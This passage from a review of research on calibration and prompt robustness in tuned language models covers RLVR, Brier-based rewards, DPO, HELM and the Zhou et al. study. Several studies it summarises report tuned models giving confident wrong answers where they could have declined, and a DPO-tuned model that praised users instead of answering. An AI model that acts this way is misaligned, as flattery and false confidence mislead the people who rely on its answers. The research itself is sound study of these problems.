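In the first, they sampled 64 answers per training question from the starting models. Between 95% and almost 100% of the answers gave the decision token a probability above 0.99, whether or not the decision was right. They conclude that RLVR had no answers with lower confidence to reinforce. This can't be the full explanation, because a right-or-wrong reward would not favour such answers even if they existed. The researchers similarly argue that if a calibrated model gave the correct label a probability of 0.7, RLVR would keep raising that probability.

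The second experiment replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different decision. The model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The model seems to copy its decision from the conclusion of the reasoning, so the probability of the decision token is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound. If rewording a question led the model to reason its way to a different answer, its confidence would probably stay high.

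The remedy adds a second loss on the decision token alone. When the decision is right, the target is 100% for that option. When it is wrong, the target is an equal probability for every option. This lowered ECE in all 12 combinations, by up to 8.4 points, and kept most of RLVR's gains in accuracy. But it cannot make the model fully calibrated. If a decision is right with probability p and there are K options, the average target for the chosen option is

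p + (1 − p) / K

For a safe-or-unsafe decision that is right 80% of the time, this is 90%. The strength of the added loss also has to be chosen carefully, because making it five times as strong lowered the smallest model's ECE on CommonsenseQA from 0.160 to 0.043 but raised it on OpenBookQA from 0.053 to 0.096.

A KL penalty lowered the same model's ECE on CommonsenseQA only slightly, from 0.244 to 0.231, as one might expect when the starting model is already overconfident.

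Yaldiz and colleagues measured robustness only as performance on new datasets and did not test rewording. On those datasets, models trained with RLVR were more accurate on average than models trained with SFT, but worse calibrated.

### Adding a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward so that stated confidence counts. With a = 1 for a right answer and a = 0 for a wrong one, their reward is

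R = a − (q − a)²

This is the usual reward minus the Brier score for one answer. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The best report is q = p, the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right averages a reward of 0.36 if it reports 60%, but only 0.20 if it reports 100%.

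Both parts of the reward are necessary. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, the honest model would earn −0.24 on average, but a model could earn a perfect 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. With the logarithmic score, another measure that is best when a model reports the true probability, the reward can favour a deliberate mistake even when it includes the correctness term. At p = 0.6, the honest model would earn about −0.07 on average, while a deliberate mistake would earn 0. Combining the correctness term with the Brier score avoids this because the Brier penalty for a confident mistake is never more than 1.

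Damani and colleagues call training with this reward RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. During RLCR, the model reasoned, answered, analysed its uncertainty and stated a confidence. The RLVR model had to state a confidence only at test time. "New data" is the average across six other datasets, which cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

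| Model | HotpotQA: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | New data: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.53 | 0.54 | 39.7% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 53.3% |
| RLVR | 0.37 | 0.50 | 63.0% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 53.9% |
| RLVR with a separate confidence model | 0.07 | 0.66 | 63.0% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 53.9% |
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 56.2% |

The RLVR model's scores are those that a model claiming 100% confidence every time would get. Its ECE equals its error rate on both HotpotQA and the new data, and its AUROC is 0.50. Its lower ECE on HotpotQA therefore came from more accurate answers, as in the Amazon study. On the new data, where accuracy barely rose, its ECE got worse.

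RLCR improved AUROC as well as ECE, so the model did more than lower its stated confidence. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Without that analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.09, whereas prompting the RLVR model to write such an analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics tests, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, at nearly the same accuracy. A version that had a short round of SFT first reached 0.08. It was also the best calibrated on new data, with an ECE of 0.18 against 0.25 for plain RLCR, but its accuracy there was seven points lower.

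An ECE of 0.21 on new data is still poor, and Damani and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes assigns high confidence to contradictory answers. Their evidence of robustness comes only from these new datasets and from repeated runs on the same question. When the model analysed the same answer several times, its stated confidence usually changed little. The main experiments did not include reworded questions. The reward also scores each question separately, so it does not directly encourage the model to give the same answer to two wordings of a question.

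### Long answers weaken the signal

A biography may contain dozens of claims, some much less certain than others, so a single confidence score for the whole text isn't very useful. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) have the model list its claims and give each a confidence score. They argue that a Brier reward gives a weak and brittle signal in this setting.

GRPO can reinforce overconfidence even when the reward includes a calibration score, because it compares whole answers, and different answers contain different claims. Suppose each claim earns 1 minus its Brier score, plus 1 point if it is right. One answer makes ten claims, eight of them right, and gives them all 100% confidence, for a total of 16 points. Another makes ten claims, seven of them right, and gives each 70%, for a total of 14.9. The second answer gains 0.9 points by being calibrated, but the first still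 scores higher because it has one more right claim, so GRPO would reinforce the first.

Honest confidence still gets the highest reward on average, so the derivation holds for each claim. The objection is that differences in content affect the reward much more than honesty does. Liu and Wang add that as training makes more claims correct, the model can easily learn to state high confidence for every claim. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B for accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of its stated confidences ended up above 0.9.

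Their alternative uses DPO. Another language model uses an automatic fact check to correct the confidences in an answer, leaving the claims unchanged. Training then favours the corrected version, which differs from the original only in confidence. DPO can teach a model to report doubt if the preference pairs reward it. A final round of GRPO improves the claims without rewarding or penalising the confidence tokens.

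The results on FactBench, a test of factual accuracy in long answers, support part of the argument:

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 0.157 | 0.605 | 78.1% |
| GRPO for accuracy and calibration together | 0.154 | 0.620 | 83.9% |
| Same, with right and wrong claims rebalanced | 0.143 | 0.621 | 83.9% |
| GRPO for calibration only, rebalanced | 0.136 | 0.602 | 78.5% |
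| DPO for calibration | 0.159 | 0.648 | 82.5% |
| DPO for calibration, then GRPO for accuracy | 0.136 | 0.667 | 84.4% |

The Brier reward did about as well as the alternative on ECE, reaching 0.136 when GRPO trained for calibration only, but it separated right claims from wrong ones poorly, with AUROC staying near 0.6. Liu and Wang consider AUROC the more useful score, because a model can get a low ECE by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. Even at their best AUROC, 0.667, many wrong claims got higher confidence than right ones.

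The full method did not improve calibration on every test. On written biographies, accuracy rose from 45.7% in the original model to 65.9%, but ECE also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang tested several datasets and two model families, but did not measure robustness to rewording in the main experiments.

### Benchmarks that give nothing for "I don't know"

The same incentive exists when developers evaluate finished models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that when a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" is never the best response, however uncertain the model is. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know".

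The paper also surveys ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a graded scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains made-up facts. The paper argues that adding a few hallucination tests would not solve the problem while most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing.

It proposes that existing benchmarks tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

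p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points. At 75% it costs 3, although the paper's text gives 2 by mistake. Unlike the Brier reward, this scoring doesn't require the model to state a probability, but testing several thresholds would show whether it declines to answer at the right times.

This part of the paper consists of a mathematical argument and a survey. It doesn't train models under the new scoring or measure robustness. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature*. OpenAI's summary, also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says that evaluations encourage guessing but don't directly cause hallucinations. A benchmark affects a model only through the choices the model's developers make to improve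 their scores. In RLVR the link is direct, because the same right-or-wrong score is the training reward.

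## Thirty-two models compared: tuned models were steadier under rewording and less cautious when wrong

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*, compared 32 models using about 4.2 million answers. Tuned models declined to answer less often, as expected if training and benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". They were also more stable when a question was reworded.

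### Models, questions and prompts

The models come from three families.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models | Exact pairs | Main kind of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (OpenAI) | 4 | 6 | 0 | Supervised fine-tuning, later RLHF |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 7 | 3 | 3 | RLHF |
| BLOOM (BigScience) | 6 | 6 | 6 | Supervised fine-tuning on many tasks |

Only the nine exact pairs, in which the base and tuned versions have the same size and pre-training, separate the effect of tuning from the effect of scale. Six of them involve no human preferences, so only the three Llama 2 pairs test preference tuning. Even those don't fully isolate its effect, because Meta also used supervised fine-tuning for safety.

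The questions fall into five sets: sums of numbers with up to 100 digits, anagrams of 3 to 20 letters, questions about the largest city within some distance of another, multiple-choice science, and 73 kinds of text transformation, such as extracting the domain from an email address. For each set, the researchers wrote 15 prompts based on textbooks, exams and websites, such as "Add 3913 and 92" and "3913 + 92 =" for the same sum. They ran every model at temperature zero, so random sampling should not explain differences between prompts.

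Automatic rules then marked each answer correct, incorrect or avoidant. The avoidant category includes refusals and hedges, but also any output that doesn't answer the question.

### How the two scores work

The prompt stability score takes a question and two of its prompts, p and p′, chosen at random:

s₁ = P( right with p′ | right with p )

s₂ = P( not right with p′ | not right with p )

stability = ( s₁ + s₂ ) / 2

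This average lies between 0.5 and 1, and Zhou and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 100. Some algebra makes the result easier to interpret. Let q be the share of the 15 prompts under which a model gets a particular question right, and let a be the average of q over all questions, which is the model's accuracy. The rescaled score is then

100 · Var(q) / ( a · (1 − a) )

This score is the percentage of the variation in correctness that depends on the question, with the rest depending on the wording. A score of 100 means that rewording a question never changes whether the model answers it correctly.

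The score can differ sharply from a flip rate. Suppose one model gets every question right under just one of the 15 prompts. Another gets half the questions right under 14 of the prompts and the other half right under only one. For both models, two randomly chosen prompts give different results 12% of the time, but the first model's stability is 0 and the second's is 75. A model that is nearly always wrong can get a very low score because its few right answers depend on the wording. When tuning raises both accuracy and stability, the higher stability doesn't necessarily mean that fewer answers change. But Zhou and colleagues also plotted results for each prompt separately, and the tuned models generally varied less there too.

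Prudence is the share of answers that are not wrong:

prudence = P( right ) + P( avoidant ) = 1 − P( wrong )

Suppose tuning changes a model from 30% right, 50% avoidant and 20% wrong to 50% right, 5% avoidant and 45% wrong. Its accuracy rises by 20 points, but its prudence falls from 80% to 55%. Zhou and colleagues also calculate how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one, which is wrong / (wrong + avoidant). Here, that share rises from 29% to 90%.

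### More right answers, and more wrong ones

Averaged over the five sets, the tuned models were right more often than the base models and more stable under rewording, but less prudent. An analysis that compared base and tuned models at similar amounts of training compute found the same trade-off, with tuned models avoiding questions much less often and giving many more wrong answers. Larger base models also gave more wrong answers than smaller ones, so tuning was not the only cause.

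In the GPT family, avoidance fell drastically from the smallest GPT-3 model to text-davinci-003, rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. It fell less in the LLaMA family. Stability also improved greatly in GPT but only modestly in LLaMA. The most striking results therefore come from the GPT family, which has no exact pairs, making it hardest to separate the effect of tuning from other changes between models.

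Tuned models were steadier under rewording, but they were still sensitive to it. In an earlier experiment on worst-case prompts, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites, Llama-2-70B-chat scored 45 points lower with the worst wording than with the best. Zhou and colleagues included this model among the tuned models they tested.

In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues asked participants, mostly non-experts, to judge whether models' answers were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, and this error was rare enough to be safe only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Tuning that replaces an obvious non-answer with a plausible mistake can therefore do harm, even if the untuned model was no better at expressing doubt.

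### How prudence relates to calibration

Lower prudence resembles overconfidence but differs from it because prudence is calculated without using the model's confidence. A model that answers every question, is right 30% of the time and always states 30% confidence has an ECE of zero but a prudence of only 30%. A model that refuses every question has perfect prudence. Zhou and colleagues did not measure ECE, so their results can't show that calibration worsened in these models.

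The base models' avoidance is also a poor measure of doubt, because much of it was text that wasn't an answer. Training a model to answer removes this kind of avoidance whether or not it changes how the model handles uncertainty. When tuned models did avoid a question, they more often said they didn't know. Zhou and colleagues call this a positive trend, but it was inconsistent and too small to make up for the overall fall in avoidance.

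A better test of caution is whether a model avoids hard questions more than easy ones. Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty from features such as the number of letters in an anagram, and checked these estimates against people's expectations. Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, but avoidance rarely rose with it. The few exceptions included the last three GPT models, all tuned, on anagrams, cities and science. Those correlations were weak, but they give no sign that the base models avoided hard questions more than easy ones and that tuning removed this tendency.

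The models also weren't reliable at any level of difficulty. The tuned models improved mostly on harder questions and still made mistakes on very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even at the lowest difficulty, after a correction for guessing on the science questions.

### Why the tuned models were more stable

Sharpening alone can't explain the gain in stability, because it doesn't change what a model answers at temperature zero. Tuning either made models better at giving an answer in the expected form or increased their margins relative to the effect of wording, as in the margin-and-noise model.

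There is good evidence that the form of the answer matters. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-3 davinci and the base LLaMA models could solve some easy questions only with carefully chosen prompts. Sclar and colleagues measured how often a model's output matched any of the valid options, right or wrong. Across 53 tasks with 10 prompt layouts each, this rate correlated with accuracy at 0.64 to 0.76 for Llama 2 models and 0.93 to 0.96 for Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. These figures mix differences between tasks with differences between layouts, so they don't show how much of the effect of layout comes from invalid answers.

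When Sclar and colleagues required models to write a valid answer, the median gap between the best and worst layouts ranged from 12 to 28 points, depending on the model. When they instead compared the probabilities of the valid options, which rules out invalid answers, the median gap was 7.5 points. Invalid answers probably account for much of the sensitivity to layout, but not all of it.

The remaining gaps persisted in the instruction-tuned Falcon model. When one layout beat another in the base model, it also did so in the tuned model only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these reversals may be noise between layouts that are almost equally good. Still, the low figure suggests that tuning changed how the model responded to layout, as well as how often it gave a valid answer.

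The evidence on margins is less direct. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, tested tuned models with 12 prompts per question. Their sensitivity score, for questions with right answers, is the chance that two different prompts give different results:

PSS = average of | Yⱼ − Yₖ | over all questions and pairs of prompts

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A question that a model gets wrong under one prompt of the 12 scores 0.17, and one it gets wrong under three scores 0.41. In each of three models, the answers to CommonsenseQA questions with the lowest scores had the highest token probabilities.

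We would expect this if larger margins protect answers from changes in wording. Zhuo and colleagues go further and describe prompt sensitivity as essentially a reflection of confidence. But the experiment compares questions within a model and includes no base models, so it doesn't show that making a model more confident would make it more stable. Lowering the temperature, for example, raises confidence but doesn't change the answers under greedy decoding, so they would be no more stable.

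A more accurate model can also be less stable. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4o had the highest accuracy of five models, 79.8%, and a sensitivity of 0.15. Llama 3 70B was less accurate, at 70.8%, but its sensitivity was only 0.07. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama tended to fail on hard problems whatever the prompt, which explains some of its stability, while GPT-4o often solved them with some prompts and not others.

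### Familiar wording may explain part of the gain

Tuning may also help mainly with prompts that resemble the training data. *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2023) compared 319 new instructions, collected from 36 graduate students in language processing, with instructions used in training. The new wordings lowered overall accuracy in all five models, by 2.2 to 5.6 points. In the 11-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5, the standard deviation across wordings rose from 2.1 to 5.2 points. The drop in accuracy did not shrink as Flan-T5 models grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

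In a further test on seven datasets, the largest Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar instruction for the right one. The wrong instruction asked for the same form of answer, which again suggests that models respond strongly to cues about format. On MMLU, where the new instructions were closer to those in training, most models' accuracy barely fell.

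Sun and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Zhou and colleagues, because Sun and colleagues did not test the corresponding base models, which might have been even more sensitive. But Zhou and colleagues chose natural prompts based on common sources, and tuned models may have seen many like them, so the gain in stability could be smaller for users who phrase their requests unusually.

### Newer comparisons of base and tuned models

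All 32 models date from 2023 or earlier, but a more recent comparison supports the finding on stability. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models from six families, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, and found that almost all the tuned models were less sensitive to changes in the prompt than their base versions. It used five prompt templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators, and found similar results with paraphrases on open-ended tasks.

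The score splits the log-odds of the right answer into contributions from individual words and combinations of words, then measures how much the important contributions change between templates, relative to their size. It doesn't measure how often answers change. With two answer options, sharpening multiplies all the contributions by the same factor, which cancels out of the score, so the tuned models' lower scores are evidence that something other than sharpening made them more stable.

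Qin and colleagues credit supervised fine-tuning for the lower sensitivity to rewording, but many chat models have also had preference tuning, which may have contributed. Including one worked example in the prompt also lowered sensitivity substantially, as Zhuo and colleagues had found for tuned models. This fits the format explanation, since an example shows the expected form of the answer.

Even the most stable model changed considerably internally. The score can range from 0, for no change, to 2, and the 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. In the cases the researchers examined, most of the important contributions changed a lot even when the answer stayed the same.

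Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured the same models before and after fine-tuning on one task, ranking web passages by how well they answer a search query. The table shows the standard deviation of ranking quality, scored from 0 to 1, across ten instructions not used in training. Choi tuned each model twice, once with a short instruction and once with a more detailed one.

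| Qwen3 model | Before | After, short instruction | After, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.091 | 0.027 | 0.030 |
| 4 billion | 0.033 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 8 billion | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.019 |

Sensitivity fell by 54% to 71% in the two smaller models. In the largest, neither training instruction produced a change distinguishable from zero, although the difference between the two was. Choi scored and ranked passages by comparing the probabilities of "Relevant" and "Irrelevant", so invalid answers could not affect the result. Uniformly stretching the gaps between scores would not change the ranking. In the smaller models, fine-tuning must therefore have reduced the effect of wording relative to the differences between passages. But these models had already been through instruction tuning, and the experiment covers one narrow task.

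The scoring method can also change the conclusion. In a second task, on product searches, Choi tuned the 8-billion-parameter model with two instructions. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose from 0.012 to 0.014 with one instruction and 0.017 with the other. When Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels instead, sensitivity fell from 0.014 to 0.012 with one and stayed at 0.014 with the other. Almost every written answer was valid, so formatting errors don't explain the difference.

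Some newer evidence is less favourable to tuning. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) reports that models trained with the usual instruction-tuning loss were often more sensitive to prompt changes than their base versions, including Llama-3-8B on every training dataset tested. It measures sensitivity with POSIX, an index of how much a change of prompt alters the probability of a response. Sharpening a model's probabilities can raise such an index without changing any answers, so this result may partly reflect higher confidence. It may also reflect real differences in training, since the paper found that giving different weights to prompt and response tokens could make models less sensitive.

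### Later models and published criticism

Zhou and colleagues also tried four models that were too new for the study: o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In an informal document, they report that o1-preview solved an anagram of "electroluminescence" but answered "mummy" when the letters spelled "yummy". On some of the hardest questions, the two o1 models worked for a minute or more and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

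These are selected examples, so they show that the problems still occurred but not how often. The examples of prompt sensitivity are especially weak evidence. Each pairs a prompt that produced a right answer with one that produced a wrong answer, but only the Llama model ran at temperature zero. The others ran in their ordinary chat interfaces, where sampling alone could have changed the answer.

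In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts raised similar concerns about the age of the models. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist, noted that the journal received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. In another informal test, he tried some of the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, who studies AI and data, objected that anagrams, long sums and questions about city distances are particularly hard for language models and that few people use them for such tasks. The measured error rates are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, although the science and text transformation sets are closer to it.

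The newer comparisons by Qin and colleagues and by Choi support the finding that tuning can make models more stable. They don't measure avoidance, so they can't show whether current models are still less prudent than their base versions.

*How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (Moros-Daval, 2025), by a co-author of the study, proposes restoring caution without retraining by replacing any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold, such as 80%, with "I don't know". This can never lower prudence, since it only turns right or wrong answers into avoidant ones, but it may discard many right answers. How many depends mainly on discrimination, because a higher threshold can offset overconfidence but can't separate right answers from wrong ones with similar confidence.

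## Small studies that scored accuracy, calibration and robustness on the same tuned models

Zhou and colleagues measured stability under rewording but not ECE, and most studies of DPO did the reverse. Combining their results means comparing different models on different questions. Stanford's HELM suite avoids this problem by scoring accuracy, calibration and robustness on the same models. Two students later used it to compare one small model before and after DPO.

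### How HELM scores the three properties

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, such as answering questions, classifying film reviews and summarising news. They reported all three scores (accuracy, calibration and robustness) on every task except the two summarisation tasks.

For calibration, they calculated ECE from the probability a model gave its answer, using ten bins with the same number of answers in each. This avoids the nearly empty bins that caused much of the noise in the earlier ten-answer example. They also measured accuracy on the 10% of answers with the highest confidence.

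For each input, the robustness score counted the model's worst result across versions with small automatic changes, such as misspellings and different capitalisation. This form of worst-case accuracy covers typing errors more than rewording. It also leaves out the layout of the prompt, which can matter far more. The 175-billion-parameter model OPT scored 79.1% on HellaSwag when each option had its own prompt, but 30.2%, close to chance, when one prompt listed all the options after five worked examples.

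On two tasks, the researchers also used contrast sets, in which people had edited the text to change the right answer. The accuracy of GLM, a 130-billion-parameter model, fell by only 1.7 points on film reviews with typos, but from 95.6% to 86.9% on the contrast set. A model whose answers stay the same after small edits does well on the typo test, even if its answers also stay the same when they should change.

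### What HELM found

Accuracy and robustness were strongly correlated across models, as one would expect when robustness is measured as a worst-case score. But the most accurate model was not always the most robust. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the third most accurate model fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the inputs contained small errors.

Accuracy and calibration had no such consistent relationship. More accurate models were better calibrated on OpenBookQA but worse calibrated on HellaSwag. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had the highest accuracy on HellaSwag, 81.5%, but an ECE of 0.286.

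At least 0.10 of that ECE must come from underconfidence. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can add no more to ECE than the share of wrong answers, here 0.185. BLOOM was about 95% accurate on film reviews with an ECE of 0.353, so overconfidence can explain at most about 0.05 of it, and the rest must be underconfidence. A high ECE in HELM is therefore often a different problem from the overconfidence that preference tuning tends to cause, and sharpening could reduce it.

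Liang and colleagues note that text-davinci-002 had the best overall results for accuracy and robustness, and that an Anthropic model came in the top three for both. These were the only large instruction-tuned models tested, so the researchers suggest that instruction tuning has broad benefits, but they don't list calibration among them. The evidence is indirect, because little is public about how OpenAI built text-davinci-002, and a comparison with other models can't isolate the effect of tuning.

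### One small model before and after DPO

Breuch and Ferreira (2025), in the Stanford course project *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, ran parts of HELM on Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on about 460,000 example conversations, then trained four copies of the fine-tuned model with DPO, each on a different set of preferences.

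One copy used UltraFeedback, a popular collection of preference pairs. For the other three, Gemma 3 12B wrote new preferred answers in an authoritative, sycophantic or persuasive style, and the rejected answers stayed the same. The table gives the resulting HELM win rates.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| SFT | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
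| DPO, UltraFeedback | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| DPO, sycophantic | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

A win rate is the share of comparisons with the other models that a model wins, so higher is better in every column, including calibration. Each model has 25 comparisons, against five other models on five tasks, and each win adds 0.04 regardless of the margin. On MMLU, for example, the SFT model beat the UltraFeedback model by only 0.478 to 0.476.

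By these ranks, SFT greatly improved accuracy and robustness but did not change calibration. DPO on UltraFeedback then lowered all three, as did DPO on authoritative answers. The sycophantic model's accuracy rank fell by almost half, while its calibration rank barely changed. The persuasive model's calibration rank stayed the same and its robustness rank improved slightly, but its accuracy rank fell somewhat.

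The ranks make some of these changes look larger than they are. Breuch and Ferreira report a 49% drop in accuracy for the sycophantic model, but that figure is the drop in its win rate. Its average score on the five tasks fell only from 0.514 to 0.490.

Two of the five tasks behind the robustness ranks, MMLU and HellaSwag, add no information about robustness, because every model's robustness score on them is identical to its accuracy score. The next table averages the original scores over the other three: BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), NaturalQuestions (questions people typed into Google) and QuAC (questions asked in a conversation). For the last two, accuracy measures how much an answer's words overlap with the reference answer.

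| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.501 | 0.154 | 0.319 |
| SFT | 0.534 | 0.145 | 0.373 |
| DPO, UltraFeedback | 0.507 | 0.172 | 0.306 |
| DPO, sycophantic | 0.495 | 0.085 | 0.275 |
| DPO, authoritative | 0.501 | 0.158 | 0.371 |
| DPO, persuasive | 0.527 | 0.085 | 0.382 |

The UltraFeedback model is still worse than the SFT model on all three scores. Its worst-case accuracy fell by more than its accuracy, so it did become more sensitive to errors in the input. The sycophantic model now has the largest gap between calibration and robustness. It ties for the best calibration but has the worst robustness, which its robustness win rate of 0.56 had hidden.

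Most of this separation comes from BoolQ, where the sycophantic model had similar accuracy to the SFT model (0.63 against 0.65) and lower ECE (0.146 against 0.240), but much lower worst-case accuracy (0.16 against 0.45). The sycophantic model often praised the user instead of answering, and small changes to the input may have triggered this more often. All the BoolQ accuracies are whole percentages, which suggests a test of about 100 questions. The difference between 45 and 16 right answers is too large to be chance, but many of the smaller differences between these models could be.

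Calibration also depended on the type of task. On MMLU and HellaSwag, both multiple-choice tests, all four DPO models had a higher ECE than the SFT model. This fits the argument by Xiao and colleagues that DPO teaches a model to put too much probability on one option. On the other three tasks, ECE was higher than the SFT model's in some cases and lower in others.

The comparison between UltraFeedback and the three styles is weak, because Breuch and Ferreira trained the models differently. They trained the UltraFeedback model for two passes over its data with β = 0.1. They stopped training the three styled models after 100 steps and used β = 0.0075, because longer training made their outputs degenerate. A lower β lets a model move further from its starting point, while fewer steps limit how far it can go, so it is hard to say whether DPO changed the UltraFeedback model or the styled models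 more. The three styled models shared the same settings, so the differences among them are better evidence that the content of the preferences matters.

A preference score would not have shown the damage from UltraFeedback. In a comparison on 50 prompts, a reward model rated the SFT model's answers above the base model's 82% of the time, and the rate was the same for the UltraFeedback model.

### TUR-DPO: lower ECE, but whose confidence?

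Preference tuning appeared to improve calibration in *TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, factual questions, summaries and dialogue. Average ECE was 0.112 after SFT, 0.101 after ordinary DPO and 0.087 after the paper's new method. Across the same three methods, the Brier score fell from 0.211 to 0.198 and then 0.189. Four other preference methods also had a lower ECE than SFT.

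TUR-DPO breaks each answer into a small graph of claims and the links between them. It then scores the reasoning, for example by looking for circular arguments and unsupported claims. With u for the quantity inside the ordinary DPO loss, the new loss is

loss = −w · log σ( u + γ · Δr )

where Δr is the difference between the two answers' reasoning scores and γ sets how much it counts. The weight w is smaller when the graphs change from one extraction to the next or when the claims are doubtful, so the model learns less from unreliable pairs. Without this weighting, ECE was 0.105, no better than ordinary DPO.

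With the formula as printed, the loss is smaller and the model learns less from a pair if the preferred answer already has the better reasoning score. This differs from the paper's description of Δr as a reward for good reasoning.

Abas and colleagues calculated these ECE figures from two outside sources of confidence instead of the tuned model's own: a separate verifier, which estimates the probability that each claim is correct, and a language model acting as a judge. They had recalibrated the verifier by fitting a temperature. Their ECE therefore measures how well outside checkers can tell whether the model's answers are right. It could fall because the answers became clearer or easier to check, even if the model's own token probabilities became more extreme.

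So the result doesn't contradict the findings on GPT-4 or open DPO models, which were based on the model's own probabilities. It would still be useful to a developer who runs a verifier on every answer. But the verifier's estimates also help set the weights during training, which may teach the model to write answers that suit the verifier. When the researchers trained with an independent verifier instead, calibration shifted slightly, and they corrected the shift by fitting the temperature again.

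Abas and colleagues also tested the robustness of calibration itself, which few studies measure, by adding harmless distractors to the prompts. ECE rose by 0.02 for ordinary DPO and stayed within 0.01 of its original value for TUR-DPO. They give no figure for the SFT model under distractors, so we can't tell whether DPO made calibration less robust than it had been. With paraphrases and filler words, accuracy fell less for TUR-DPO than for DPO, but they don't say by how much.

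In another experiment, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in some of the training pairs, which worsened both accuracy and calibration. With 30% of the pairs swapped, ordinary DPO's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 58.7% to 42.1%, and its ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.162. TUR-DPO's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 51.3%, and its ECE rose from 0.087 to 0.124.

The ECE figures need some caution because the paper presents 0.101 and 0.087 as averages across tasks in one place and as results for school mathematics in another. It also reports that TUR-DPO's calibration gap was at most 6.4 points in any confidence range, yet its ECE, which is an average of such gaps, was 8.7 points. Different bins might explain part of this discrepancy.

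### Llama 2 before and after chat tuning

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 2 7B with the chat version, which was tuned partly with RLHF. They took 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions and sampled 12 answers per question, either all from one wording of the question or spread over several paraphrases. They counted a model as uncertain if its answers differed a lot in meaning.

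Both of their scores were worse for the chat model. When all 12 answers came from one wording, the chat model's AUROC was 0.792 on TriviaQA and 0.681 on NaturalQuestions, compared with 0.875 and 0.778 for the base model. AUROC measures discrimination, although Cox and colleagues call it calibration, so the result doesn't show that the chat model was overconfident.

Their sensitivity score is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between paraphrases rather than between samples for the same paraphrase. With two paraphrases and six samples of each, the score was 38.0% for the chat model and 34.0% for the base model on TriviaQA, and 32.1% and 25.5% on NaturalQuestions. A model whose answers didn't depend on wording would still score about 16.7%, because each paraphrase's average is estimated from only six samples.

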